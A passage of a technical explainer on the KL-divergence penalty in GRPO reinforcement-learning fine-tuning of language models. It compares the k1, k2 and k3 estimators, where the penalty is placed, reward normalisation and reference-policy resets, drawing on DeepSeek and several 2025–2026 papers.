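The value function that PPO uses to calculate advantages is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to be accurate at every token but the reward model usually scores only the last one.

GRPO compares answers with each other instead. For each question, the old policy writes a group of G answers and a reward model scores them. The advantage of answer i is

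A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

and every token in the answer gets this same advantage. If two of four answers earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Shao and colleagues note that this suits reward models, which developers typically train on comparisons between answers to the same question.

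The rest of the objective resembles PPO's. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(ρ A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β k3,

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the old policy, ε is the clip range, and k3 is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy at that token. It averages this over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. The KL term sits outside the clipping, whereas InstructGPT's penalty was part of the advantage, so clipping limited its effect as well.

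### What normalisation would do to a penalty in the reward

The table shows the advantages four answers would get if GRPO kept the penalty in the reward, as InstructGPT did, and subtracted β times each answer's log-ratio before comparing rewards within the group. Here β is 0.04, the value Shao and colleagues used. In one case only answers 1 and 2 are correct, and in the other all four are.

| Answer | Log-ratio (nats) | Penalty | Two correct: no penalty | Two correct: penalty in reward | All correct: no penalty | All correct: penalty in reward |
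|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.8 | +1 | +0.45 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.4 | +1 | +1.34 | 0 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.6 | −1 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.45 | 0 | +1.34 |

The problem is clearest when all the answers are correct, because the rewards are then equal and only the penalties differ. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales these differences to a standard deviation of 1, so the update gives small differences in log-ratio as much weight as it normally gives the difference between right and wrong answers. β cancels out, so a coefficient a thousand times smaller would give the same advantages, apart from the effect of any small constant added to avoid dividing by zero.

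When the penalty is in the loss and all responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and only the KL term affects the update, with strength β, as a developer would expect from a coefficient.

Putting the penalty in the loss causes a distortion of its own, however, because GRPO divides the reward, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation. In the original units of reward, the penalty's coefficient is therefore β times the standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.12 when one in 64 is, so a nat of KL is penalised only a quarter as much on the harder question. If the penalty were inside the reward, the coefficient would be the same on both questions, because normalisation would divide the reward and the penalty by the same number. GRPO thus no longer maximises expected reward minus a fixed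 β times the KL, because the coefficient differs between questions and changes as the policy gets better at them.

A developer could also avoid the problem by normalising the task rewards first and then subtracting the penalty, treated as a constant, from each token's advantage. This would preserve β's strength without giving the penalty a gradient of its own. Advantages would then differ between tokens, but that is not a serious obstacle, because they already do in one version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. This version, called process supervision, scores each step of a solution, normalises the scores, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

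*DeepSeekMath* compares GRPO with fine-tuning on correct samples, scoring whole answers with scoring each step, and one round of training with two. None of these experiments varies where the penalty is applied, so the only support for the move is the argument about advantages.

Moving the penalty to the loss may also have helped with long answers, although Shao and colleagues don't mention this. A penalty in the reward adds up over the response, so it is usually larger for longer answers. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 nats per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens accumulates 100 nats. At β = 0.04, this gives a penalty of 4, four times a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The policy could reduce the penalty by writing shorter answers. A penalty in the loss changes the probabilities of the tokens in a sampled answer, but it doesn't lower the answer's advantage for being long. This mattered little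 in *DeepSeekMath*, where answers had at most 1,024 tokens, but later reasoning models write far longer ones.

### From the log-ratio to k3

Shao and colleagues also changed the estimator. InstructGPT used the plain log-ratio, k1, while GRPO uses k3, from Schulman's 2020 note.

Write u for the reference policy's probability of a sampled response or token divided by the policy's probability, so that k1 = −log u. Schulman had been using another estimator in his own code,

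k2 = ½ (log u)².

Every sample of k2 is positive or zero, and shows how far apart the two probabilities are, whichever is larger. Its average differs from the KL divergence, but only slightly when the two distributions are close. The functions of u that k1 and k2 average have the same second derivative at u = 1. For a small change in the policy, that second derivative determines the size of the divergence, so the average of k2 matches the KL to second order.

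To remove the bias, Schulman started from k1 and added a quantity whose average is known to be zero, a standard technique called a control variate. The average of u over the policy's samples is

Σ_y π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y) = 1,

so u − 1 averages zero, and −log u + λ(u − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL for any λ. The best λ depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. Schulman chose λ = 1 because the logarithm never rises above its tangent line at 1, which means that log u ≤ u − 1. This gives

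k3 = (u − 1) − log u,

which is never negative.

The example with three answers from the start shows the difference. At the β = 1 optimum, the true KL is 0.109 nats. A sample gives one of two values, depending on whether the policy produced the rewarded answer:

| | Unrewarded answer (60% of samples) | Rewarded answer (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.295 | 0.705 | 0.109 |
| k2 | 0.044 | 0.248 | 0.126 |
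| k3 | 0.048 | 0.199 | 0.109 |

Schulman tested the estimators with ten million samples from normal distributions of variance 1, with means 0.1 apart in one test and 1 apart in the other. In this table, spread means the standard deviation of a single sample's estimate divided by the true KL. For these distributions, exact formulas exist. At a true KL of K nats, the variance of k1 is 2K and the variance of k3 is e^(2K) − 1 − 2K. The last two rows use these formulas, and the corresponding ones for k2, to extend his results to larger distances. Both k1 and k3 are unbiased.

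| True KL (nats) | Bias of k2 | Spread of k1 | Spread of k2 | Spread of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (Schulman) | 0.2% | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 (Schulman) | 25% | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 2 (calculated) | 100% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 5 (calculated) | 250% | 0.6 | 3.5 | 30 |

For the same precision, k1 needs about 200 times as many samples as k3 at a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, but only 1.4 times as many at 0.5 nats. Schulman concluded from tests at these two values that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2, which is fair at those divergences. But k3's advantage over k1 ends at about 0.63 nats, and beyond that k3 quickly becomes much worse.

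GRPO applies k3 to one token at a time, and the KL at a single token is usually small, so GRPO mostly works in the range where k3 does well. But Zhang (2025), in *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens*, points out that Schulman wrote about probability distributions in general, not about training language models. Schulman did mention reinforcement learning as a field where people often use KL only as a diagnostic during training, whereas GRPO differentiates the estimate and uses the gradient to update the model.

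### Where k3 fails as an estimate

Even as a measurement, k3 can fail when the policy has almost stopped producing something that the reference policy produces fairly often. Suppose the reference gives one token a probability of 10%, and training lowers the policy's probability for that token to one in a million while the other tokens keep their relative proportions. The true KL is 0.105 nats.

On nearly every sample, u is 0.9 and k3 is 0.005. Once in a million samples, the policy produces the suppressed token, and both u and k3 are then about 100,000. These rare samples make the average correct, but the estimate from a batch without one is a twentieth of the true KL. The standard deviation of k3 is about 100 nats. For k1 it is about 0.01, because k1 is the negative logarithm of u, which is only −11.5 when u is 100,000.

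Reinforcement learning creates this situation by design, since it lowers the probability of tokens that lead to wrong answers. In general, the variance of u is Σ π_ref(y)²/π(y) − 1. It can be infinite when there are infinitely many possible responses and the policy's probabilities shrink fast enough relative to the reference's.

Amini and colleagues saw the effect in a real language model. They trained GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts and estimated the trained model's KL divergence from the model before DPO, measured over whole responses. The table gives the mean estimate and its standard deviation, averaged over prompts. The last row shows their own estimator, which takes an exact average over the next token at each position.

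| Estimator | One sample per prompt | Ten samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate with the best λ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact average over the next token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The spread of k3 was about 16 times that of k1. The worst samples were negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the trained model almost never wrote. The problem was most severe for neutral and negative prompts. Choosing the best λ removed the damage but brought no visible improvement over k1, so the extra term did not help with the two models this far apart.

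k3 is unbiased in theory, but its average here was 0.48 nats too low. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in calculating u. Another possible cause is that the samples included none of the responses with an enormous u. The average of u would then be below 1, making the estimate too low, by at most 1 nat compared with k1 on the same samples.

This test is harder for k3 than its use in GRPO, because the test uses whole responses and a KL of almost 7 nats. k3 could still be unreliable for single tokens whose probability has changed a great deal.

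For u − 1 to average zero, the policy must also be able to produce every response that the reference can. Otherwise, the average of u is less than 1. Shao and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which normally leaves out the least likely tokens, so the average of u − 1 probably wasn't exactly zero in their runs. The samples must come from the current policy too. GRPO draws them from the old policy and doesn't reweight the KL term. This makes no difference in *DeepSeekMath*, which updates the policy only once after each round of sampling, but with several updates per round, k3 becomes biased. Amini and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each sample's log-ratio by the response's current probability divided by its probability under the old policy.

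### An exact average over the next token

Amini and colleagues' estimator uses Rao-Blackwellisation, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. In the example with the suppressed token, the estimator would give 0.105 whether or not the rare token came up.

On the film reviews, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. The improvement is limited because the earlier tokens of each response are still random, and the KL at later tokens depends on them.

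The estimator's sum over the vocabulary at every position adds little computation, because a language model already calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary when it chooses the next one, and that takes more work than the sum. Memory can be a bigger obstacle. For a response of 1,000 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, a program that stores every probability keeps about 50 million from each model, while k1 and k3 need only 1,000. One reason Schulman gives for estimating the KL by sampling is simpler code, which stores one log-probability per token instead of a whole distribution.

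Amini and colleagues also derived a gradient from their estimator and used it to train GPT-2 to write positive reviews. Over five runs, reward and KL varied much less than with the gradient derived from k1. They then trained 18 models with each method, using β from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Their estimator produced 76% of these, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. So lower noise can improve the trade-off between reward and KL, at least for a small model on an easy task. The training comparison did not include k3, so we can't tell from it how much GRPO would gain.

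### DeepSeek's settings

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind *DeepSeekMath*, used GRPO again for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the training. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, so its first reference policy was the pretrained model.

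| | DeepSeekMath-RL | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Trained reward model | Rules that check the answer and its format |
| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Reference policy replaced | At the start of each outer iteration | Every 400 steps |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Learning rate | 10^−6 | 3 × 10^−6 |

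Because GRPO normalises rewards, these coefficients measure the KL penalty in standard deviations of reward per nat. A gain of one standard deviation offsets 25 nats of KL at β = 0.04 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. If the policy gets a question right half the time and rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the coefficients are 0.02 and 0.0005 in ordinary units of reward. These figures assume that the gradient of the KL term is accurate.

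*DeepSeekMath*'s penalty is thus in the same range as InstructGPT's, while R1-Zero's is closer to Anthropic's but even weaker on this measure. The source of the reward probably explains much of the difference. Shao and colleagues used a reward model, which the policy could exploit. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would have taken more computation. A rule that checks the final answer gives the policy much less to exploit, so there is less need for a penalty.

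Both models improved with these settings. DeepSeekMath-RL's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. These gains come from complete training runs, so they do not show what the penalty contributed.

Guo and colleagues did need a reward model for general requests in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1. They used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. This was a form of early stopping, which Gao and colleagues had found to have much the same effect as a KL penalty.

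Clipping barely constrained the policy in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. Guo and colleagues set ε to 10, so for a positive advantage the limit applies only once a token's probability has grown elevenfold. For a negative advantage the lower limit is −9, which a probability ratio can never reach. They explain that a small ε removes the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a large one can make training unstable.

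The *Nature* paper also writes k3 differently from *DeepSeekMath*, which computes it for each token. The *Nature* formula uses the probabilities of whole responses, as does the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which gives the same KL settings. The two versions can produce very different values. If the policy gives every token in a 10,000-token answer a log-probability 0.001 lower than the reference does, the token-level estimates add up to 0.005 nats, but for the whole answer log u is 10 and k3 is about 22,000. Even at β = 0.001, that answer would add 22 to the loss, far more than a typical advantage. The printed formula may be shorthand for the token-level version, so anyone reproducing the method should check the code before copying the formula.

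### What a moving reference does to the objective

DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. After each replacement, the KL penalty no longer discouraged earlier changes to the policy.

As with the reference updates in TR-DPO, k rounds that each reach their optimum for the same reward end where a single round with a coefficient of β/k would. The three-answer example shows how quickly this adds up at β = 1, when each round begins with the previous optimum as its reference:

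| Round | Probability of the rewarded answer | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.45 |

The KL divergence in the penalty never exceeds 0.12 nats, but the policy ends up 1.45 nats from where it started. A moving reference therefore limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not in total. PPO's clipping against the old policy works similarly, but over a few updates instead of hundreds.

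R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stretches of 400 steps between resets. If each stretch had reached its optimum, the result would have matched training with a fixed reference and a coefficient of about 0.00004. Real training stops far short of the optimum even at 0.001, so this figure is a limit rather than an estimate. In practice, resets matter mainly because they remove the pull towards the pretrained model, which would otherwise grow as the policy moved away from it.

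Resetting the reference also improves the k3 estimate. If the original model gave a token high probability and the policy now gives it very low probability, u is huge on the rare occasions when the token is sampled. After a reset, the reference also gives the token low probability, so u is close to 1 again, where k3 works well.

In *DeepSeekMath* the reset had a further purpose, because the reward model changed too. At the end of each outer iteration, the algorithm continues training the reward model on answers from the latest policy, mixed with 10% of earlier data, and then makes the latest policy the reference. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy near text on which the reward model was reliable. If new training data change where the reward model is reliable, it makes sense to move the reference too. Shao and colleagues tried two rounds and found a significant improvement,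 most of it in the first. Because they changed the reward model and the reference together, the result doesn't show that the reset was useful by itself.

That reason doesn't apply to R1-Zero, whose rules for checking answers stayed the same throughout training. There, resetting the reference mainly gave the policy more freedom to move away from the pretrained model. The resets also meant that the KL in the loss couldn't measure total drift, since it returned to zero every 400 steps. To measure that drift, a developer has to keep a copy of the original model and compare the policy with it.

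## Does the penalty in GRPO's loss push the model in the intended direction?

The penalty pushes the model in the intended direction only while the policy is close to the reference. GRPO subtracts k3, an estimate of the reverse KL, from its objective, but the gradient of k3 is on average the gradient of the forward KL at each token. The two divergences are almost equal for small changes to the policy but very different for large ones. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) identified this as an error in widely used training code. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses it further and argues that developers should choose a penalty based on its gradient, not on how well it estimates the KL.

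### The gradient has two parts

Take any estimate k(y) of the KL, such as k1, and its average over the policy's responses, Σ_y π(y) k(y). A small change to the model's parameters affects this average in two ways. It changes k(y) for each response, because the formula for k contains π(y). It also changes how often the policy produces each response. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

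∇ Σ_y π(y) k(y) = E_π[∇k(y)] + E_π[k(y) ∇log π(y)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The second term uses ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), which turns a sum over all responses into an average over samples.

Putting the estimate in the loss keeps only the first of these terms, and putting it in the reward keeps only the second. In the loss, the training software differentiates k(y) for the responses in the batch. Those responses are already fixed, so the calculation omits how a different policy would have produced different ones. In the reward, k(y) is a constant that multiplies ∇log π(y), just as the reward does. If the estimate is unbiased, the two terms together give the gradient of the KL, but either one alone may not.

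One more fact is needed to work out each case. Probabilities always add up to 1, so

E_π[∇log π(y)] = Σ_y ∇π(y) = 0.

Multiplying ∇log π(y) by the same constant for every response therefore has no effect on average.

### What each combination does

As before, u is the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's, so k1 = −log u, k2 = ½ (log u)² and k3 = u − 1 − log u.

**k1 in the reward** gives the correct gradient. The reference policy doesn't depend on the parameters, so ∇k1 = ∇log π, which averages to zero. The second term is therefore the whole gradient of the reverse KL:

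∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log (π/π_ref) ∇log π].

This is the placement that InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant used.

**With k1 in the loss**, the gradient keeps only the term that averages to zero. That term doesn't depend on the reference policy, so the penalty adds noise to training without pulling the policy towards the reference.

**k2 in the loss** is correct if the whole response counts as one action. Its derivative is ∇k2 = log (π/π_ref) ∇log π, the expression inside the average above. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, and putting it in the loss leaves out half of the gradient, but the two errors cancel. Liu and colleagues say this equivalence was previously unrecognised, although Tang and Munos had derived the same gradient a few months earlier.

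**k3 in the loss**, GRPO's choice, has the derivative ∇k3 = (1 − u) ∇log π. The 1 averages to zero, which leaves

−E_π[u ∇log π] = −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This is the gradient of the forward KL (which Tang and Munos call the reverse). The log-ratio in k3 measures the reverse KL, but its gradient averages to zero. The pull towards the reference therefore comes entirely from u − 1, which Schulman had added only to reduce noise. Multiplying u − 1 by a constant λ would leave the estimate of the reverse KL unbiased but make the pull λ times as strong.

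**Putting k3 in the reward** multiplies ∇log π by u − 1 − log u. The −log u term gives the reverse KL's gradient, which is correct, but the u term adds the forward KL's gradient with the wrong sign. So the penalty pushes the reverse KL down but the forward KL up.

The table shows the weight on ∇log π for a token with a reference probability of 0.25, the value Liu and colleagues use to compare the formulas. A positive weight lowers the token's probability and a negative weight raises it.

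| Policy's probability | Correct weight | k3 in loss | k3 in reward | k1 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.2 | −24 | +20.8 | +1 |
| 0.1 | −0.92 | −1.5 | +0.58 | +1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.5 | +0.69 | +0.5 | +0.19 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +1.28 | +0.72 | +0.56 | +1 |

With k3 in the loss, the weight always has the right sign, but it is too small when the policy's probability is above the reference's and too large when it is below. The weight also never exceeds 1. If the policy gives a probability of 0.9 to a token that the reference would choose once in a million times, the correct weight is 13.7, but k3's is just under 1. So GRPO's penalty falls furthest short of the correct weight on text that the reference would hardly ever write, where a penalty against over-optimisation is most needed.

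When a token is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, a weight of −24 overstates the average effect. The policy chooses a token with a probability of 0.01 only once in a hundred samples, so the average contribution is −0.24, compared with −0.03 for the correct gradient. But that contribution comes entirely from the one sample in a hundred that contains the token, which makes training noisier. In the earlier example of a suppressed token, the weight is about −100,000 on the rare occasions when the token appears. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of k3's weight is the chi-squared divergence, the same quantity that made k3 unreliable as an estimate. They suggest a penalty from the MiniMax-01 model as a more stable alternative, since its weight is π − π_ref, which stays between −1 and 1.

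The two k3 columns sum to the correct weight in every row because together they contain both parts of the gradient. Using k3 only in the reward is dangerous because it gives the highest weight to the token that the policy has suppressed most, which suppresses that token further.

### A different optimum

The forward KL also has a different optimum. For expected reward minus β times the forward KL, Tang and Munos give the solution

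π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with three answers, where the two unrewarded answers start with 80% of the probability, the two penalties leave them with these shares:

| β | Share left under reverse KL | Share left under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 55.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 7.8% |
| 0.01 | about 10^−41 % | 0.8% |

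The share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward KL, but exponentially under the reverse KL. GRPO's penalty therefore preserves alternatives better than its formula suggests, at least at the optimum. But at β = 1 it constrains the policy slightly less than the reverse KL does, so neither penalty is stronger at every β.

Tang and Munos confirmed the difference on a small problem with 100 possible responses, where they could compute the exact gradient. With k3 in the loss and a reward to maximise, the policy moved towards the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one, and larger samples did not correct this. When they minimised the KL alone, k3 reduced it more slowly than the correct gradient. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose, probably because random updates made the policy drift.

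The results for language models depended on how far the policy was from the reference. One experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 problems from MATH. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL. Runs with k1 in the loss reached the same reward only at a higher KL, as they would with no penalty.

In the second experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by reducing its KL from the larger one. The two models started far apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily lowered the reverse KL, while k3 made little progress, partly because it was minimising a different divergence. Still, the result shows that the choice between them matters when the models are far apart. An ordinary reinforcement-learning run with a moderate penalty is more like the first experiment. A long run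 with a very weak penalty may not be, but Tang and Munos did not test one.

### An early token changes what comes later

The derivations so far treat a response as a single action, but GRPO applies k3 to each token separately. This leaves out part of the gradient even when the formula for each token is correct.

Suppose the first token of a response is either A or B, and both the policy and the reference choose each half the time. After A the two models continue identically, and after B the KL between their continuations is 5 nats. The KL of the whole response is then 2.5 nats, which the policy could reduce to 2.02 by choosing A 60% of the time. That total includes the 0.02 nats added by changing the first token's probabilities. A token-level penalty doesn't push the policy towards A, because the two models have the same distribution over the first token.

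The full gradient gives each token the log-ratios of all the tokens from that position onwards:

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[Σ_t (Σ_{s≥t} log-ratio_s) ∇log π(y_t)].

Earlier log-ratios drop out, because a token can't change the text before it. A penalty in PPO's reward includes the later log-ratios automatically. In the InstructGPT example the three tokens had log-ratios of 0.5, −0.1 and 1.0:

| Token | Full gradient | k2 in loss, per token | k3 in loss, per token |
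|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.63 |

The full gradient's weight on token 2 is positive because the token led to a large log-ratio at token 3, while the token-level penalties push its probability up. (These are the weights before subtracting a baseline. If later log-ratios were always about this large, a good baseline would remove most of the push.)

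k2 in the loss gives the full gradient if a developer first adds up the log-ratios and then takes half the square of the total. The same change doesn't help k3. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token answer with a total log u of 10, k3's weight for the whole answer would be about −22,000.

Tang and Munos found that when the smaller Llama model was imitating the larger one, the full gradient lowered the KL faster than the best token-level version. The KL fell faster still when they subtracted the average log-ratio of the other responses or dropped the log-ratios of earlier tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) bases a training method on the missing term, and its results on mathematics appear below.

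### Samples from an older policy

As mentioned earlier, k3 becomes biased when GRPO updates the policy several times on the same batch, because GRPO doesn't reweight the KL term for samples from the old policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, replace k3 with w × k3, where the importance weight is

w = π / π_old,

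the same ratio that GRPO already applies to the advantage.

The correction also fixes the direction of the gradient at each token. The weight w depends on the current policy, so the software differentiates it too, and this restores the part of the gradient that the loss placement leaves out:

∇(w k3) = w (k3 + 1 − u) ∇log π = w log (π/π_ref) ∇log π.

For example, at a policy probability of 0.5, k3 is 0.19 and 1 − u is 0.5, which add up to the correct weight of 0.69. The correction works even with one update per batch, when w equals 1, as long as the software doesn't treat w as a constant. It still leaves out a token's effect on later tokens and the chance that the current policy would have written different text before that token.

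Correcting for the whole response would require multiplying all its token weights together, and the product can be very large. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. A penalty in PPO's reward avoids this product by using the token-level ratio and clipping that PPO already applies to the advantage, although this is also only approximately correct.

The missing weight makes k1 in the loss worse than useless. If the samples come from the old policy, its average gradient is no longer zero:

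E_old[∇log π] = −∇KL(π_old ‖ π).

Minimising the penalty then increases this divergence, so training pushes the policy away from the one that generated the samples.

Zhang and colleagues tested a family of methods with corrected weights on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One version reached 52% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination at its best checkpoint, compared with 41% for GRPO. They also used a different clipping rule, filtered the prompts by difficulty, and regularly replaced the reference with the current policy, so the result doesn't show how much the corrected weights contributed.

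### Training with each combination

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) gives the most direct comparison of k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. Its first experiment checked the gradients on a small model of binary sequences, where the exact gradient is known. Only k1 in the reward had low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with the initial model as the reference and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. In these runs, they sampled five responses per prompt, all from the current policy and each at most 1,024 tokens long. They calculated advantages with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward.

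With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β for both models. This may be because the penalty pushes suppressed tokens down further, as shown in the table of weights.

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen's was unstable at β = 1 and stable at 0.05. Qwen's run at 0.1 is listed as unstable in a figure caption but as stable in the paper's text. The stable Qwen runs performed much like training without a penalty. Liu and colleagues also found that k1 in the loss at β = 0.5 made almost no difference compared with no penalty, except that a 7-billion-parameter model suddenly drifted further from the reference late in training. Both results are what one would expect from noise that averages to zero, because its effect depends on its size and on how sensitive the model is to it.

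The other two combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were stable. Shah and colleagues compared the trained models on two mathematics tests (MATH500 and MATH²) and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. They averaged 32 answers per question over three random seeds. k1 in the reward did better on every test, with these average gains over k3 in the loss:

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
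|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are relative, so a gain of 6.21% would raise a score of 50% to about 53%. The paper doesn't state which β the Llama figures refer to.

k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss differ in both the estimator and the placement. To separate the two, Shah and colleagues also put each estimator in the reward and the loss at once, which restores the full gradient. With Qwen at β = 0.1, both of these versions beat k3 in the loss. k1 in the reward alone was still the best on mathematics, and k3 in both places was the best on science. This supports the explanation based on gradients, because k3 performed well once its gradient was correct.

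It is less clear how a correct gradient leads to better answers. Putting k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, as the derivation predicts, and putting k1 in the reward led to lower entropy. Shah and colleagues say neither observation directly explains the difference in performance.

### When the samples are several updates old

Large training systems often generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so the responses come from a policy that is several updates old. None of the four combinations has a correct gradient then. Shah and colleagues tested the combinations on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and β = 0.005. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained for up to 350 steps at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level means older samples.

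Training was unstable without a penalty. Putting k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, but putting k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward did not. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10, where k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every test.

A penalty can be useful even when its gradient is only roughly right. For stability, it may be enough that the penalty pulls the policy back towards a fixed model, which both stable combinations do. The failure of k1 in the loss is easier to explain with old samples than with fresh ones, because with old samples k1 pushes the policy away from the policy that generated them.

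### Does the same β mean the same strength?

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable combinations at equal values of β, but the total effect of the penalty on the policy can still be quite different between them. With k1 in the reward, RLOO weights each token by the response's total log-ratio minus the average total for the other responses. With k3 in the loss, each token's weight depends only on its own log-ratio.

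A lower β gave higher scores with both combinations, so if k1 in the reward was the weaker constraint at a given β, that alone could explain some of its advantage. Training without any penalty also did best in another experiment, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 predicted the inputs and outputs of computer programs. The smallest β in the MATH runs was 0.05, close to *DeepSeekMath*'s 0.04 but 50 times the value used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, although the comparison is approximate because GRPO normalises rewards.

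Liu and colleagues show the same problem with two penalties in the loss. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on 7,300 problems at β = 0.5. These are average scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests:

| | 7B: mathematics | 7B: general | 1.5B: mathematics | 1.5B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
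| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, and the rewards varied less during training. They take this as evidence for k2. But k3 scored slightly higher on all four averages, and both scored far below training without a penalty. At this β the main effect of a more accurate penalty was to hold the model closer to a weak starting point.

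The general scores also suggest that some of these differences have little to do with reasoning. Before training, the smaller model got 3.5% on ARC-Challenge, a science test where random guessing would get about 25% because most questions have four options. The model probably scored so low because it rarely gave its answer in a usable form. Training on mathematics without a penalty raised the score to 43.7%, while training with k2 and k3 raised it only to 7.8% and 11.3%.

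A similar effect may have increased Qwen2.5-7B's 19% gain on science in the study by Shah and colleagues, since it is a pretrained model without instruction tuning. Llama, which was already instruction-tuned, gained less than 4% on science.

A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each penalty, or plot reward against the KL each run reached. Tang and Munos plotted training reward against KL and found similar curves for k3 in the loss and the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy on separate tests, so the two results don't directly conflict. Together, they are good reason to avoid k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward, and weaker evidence that k1 in the reward beats k3 in the loss when each has its best β.

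### With GRPO's own normalisation

Shah and colleagues recommend defaulting to penalties with a correct gradient, such as k1 in the reward. That advice depends on how the method calculates advantages. RLOO subtracts an average from the rewards but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, the variant Shah and colleagues used for the Countdown runs, doesn't divide by it either.

Standard GRPO does divide by the group's standard deviation. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the penalty in the reward before this normalisation and trained three Qwen3 models on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Training collapsed for all three. The earlier table of four answers shows the same problem, with small differences in log-ratio becoming full-sized advantages when every answer was correct.

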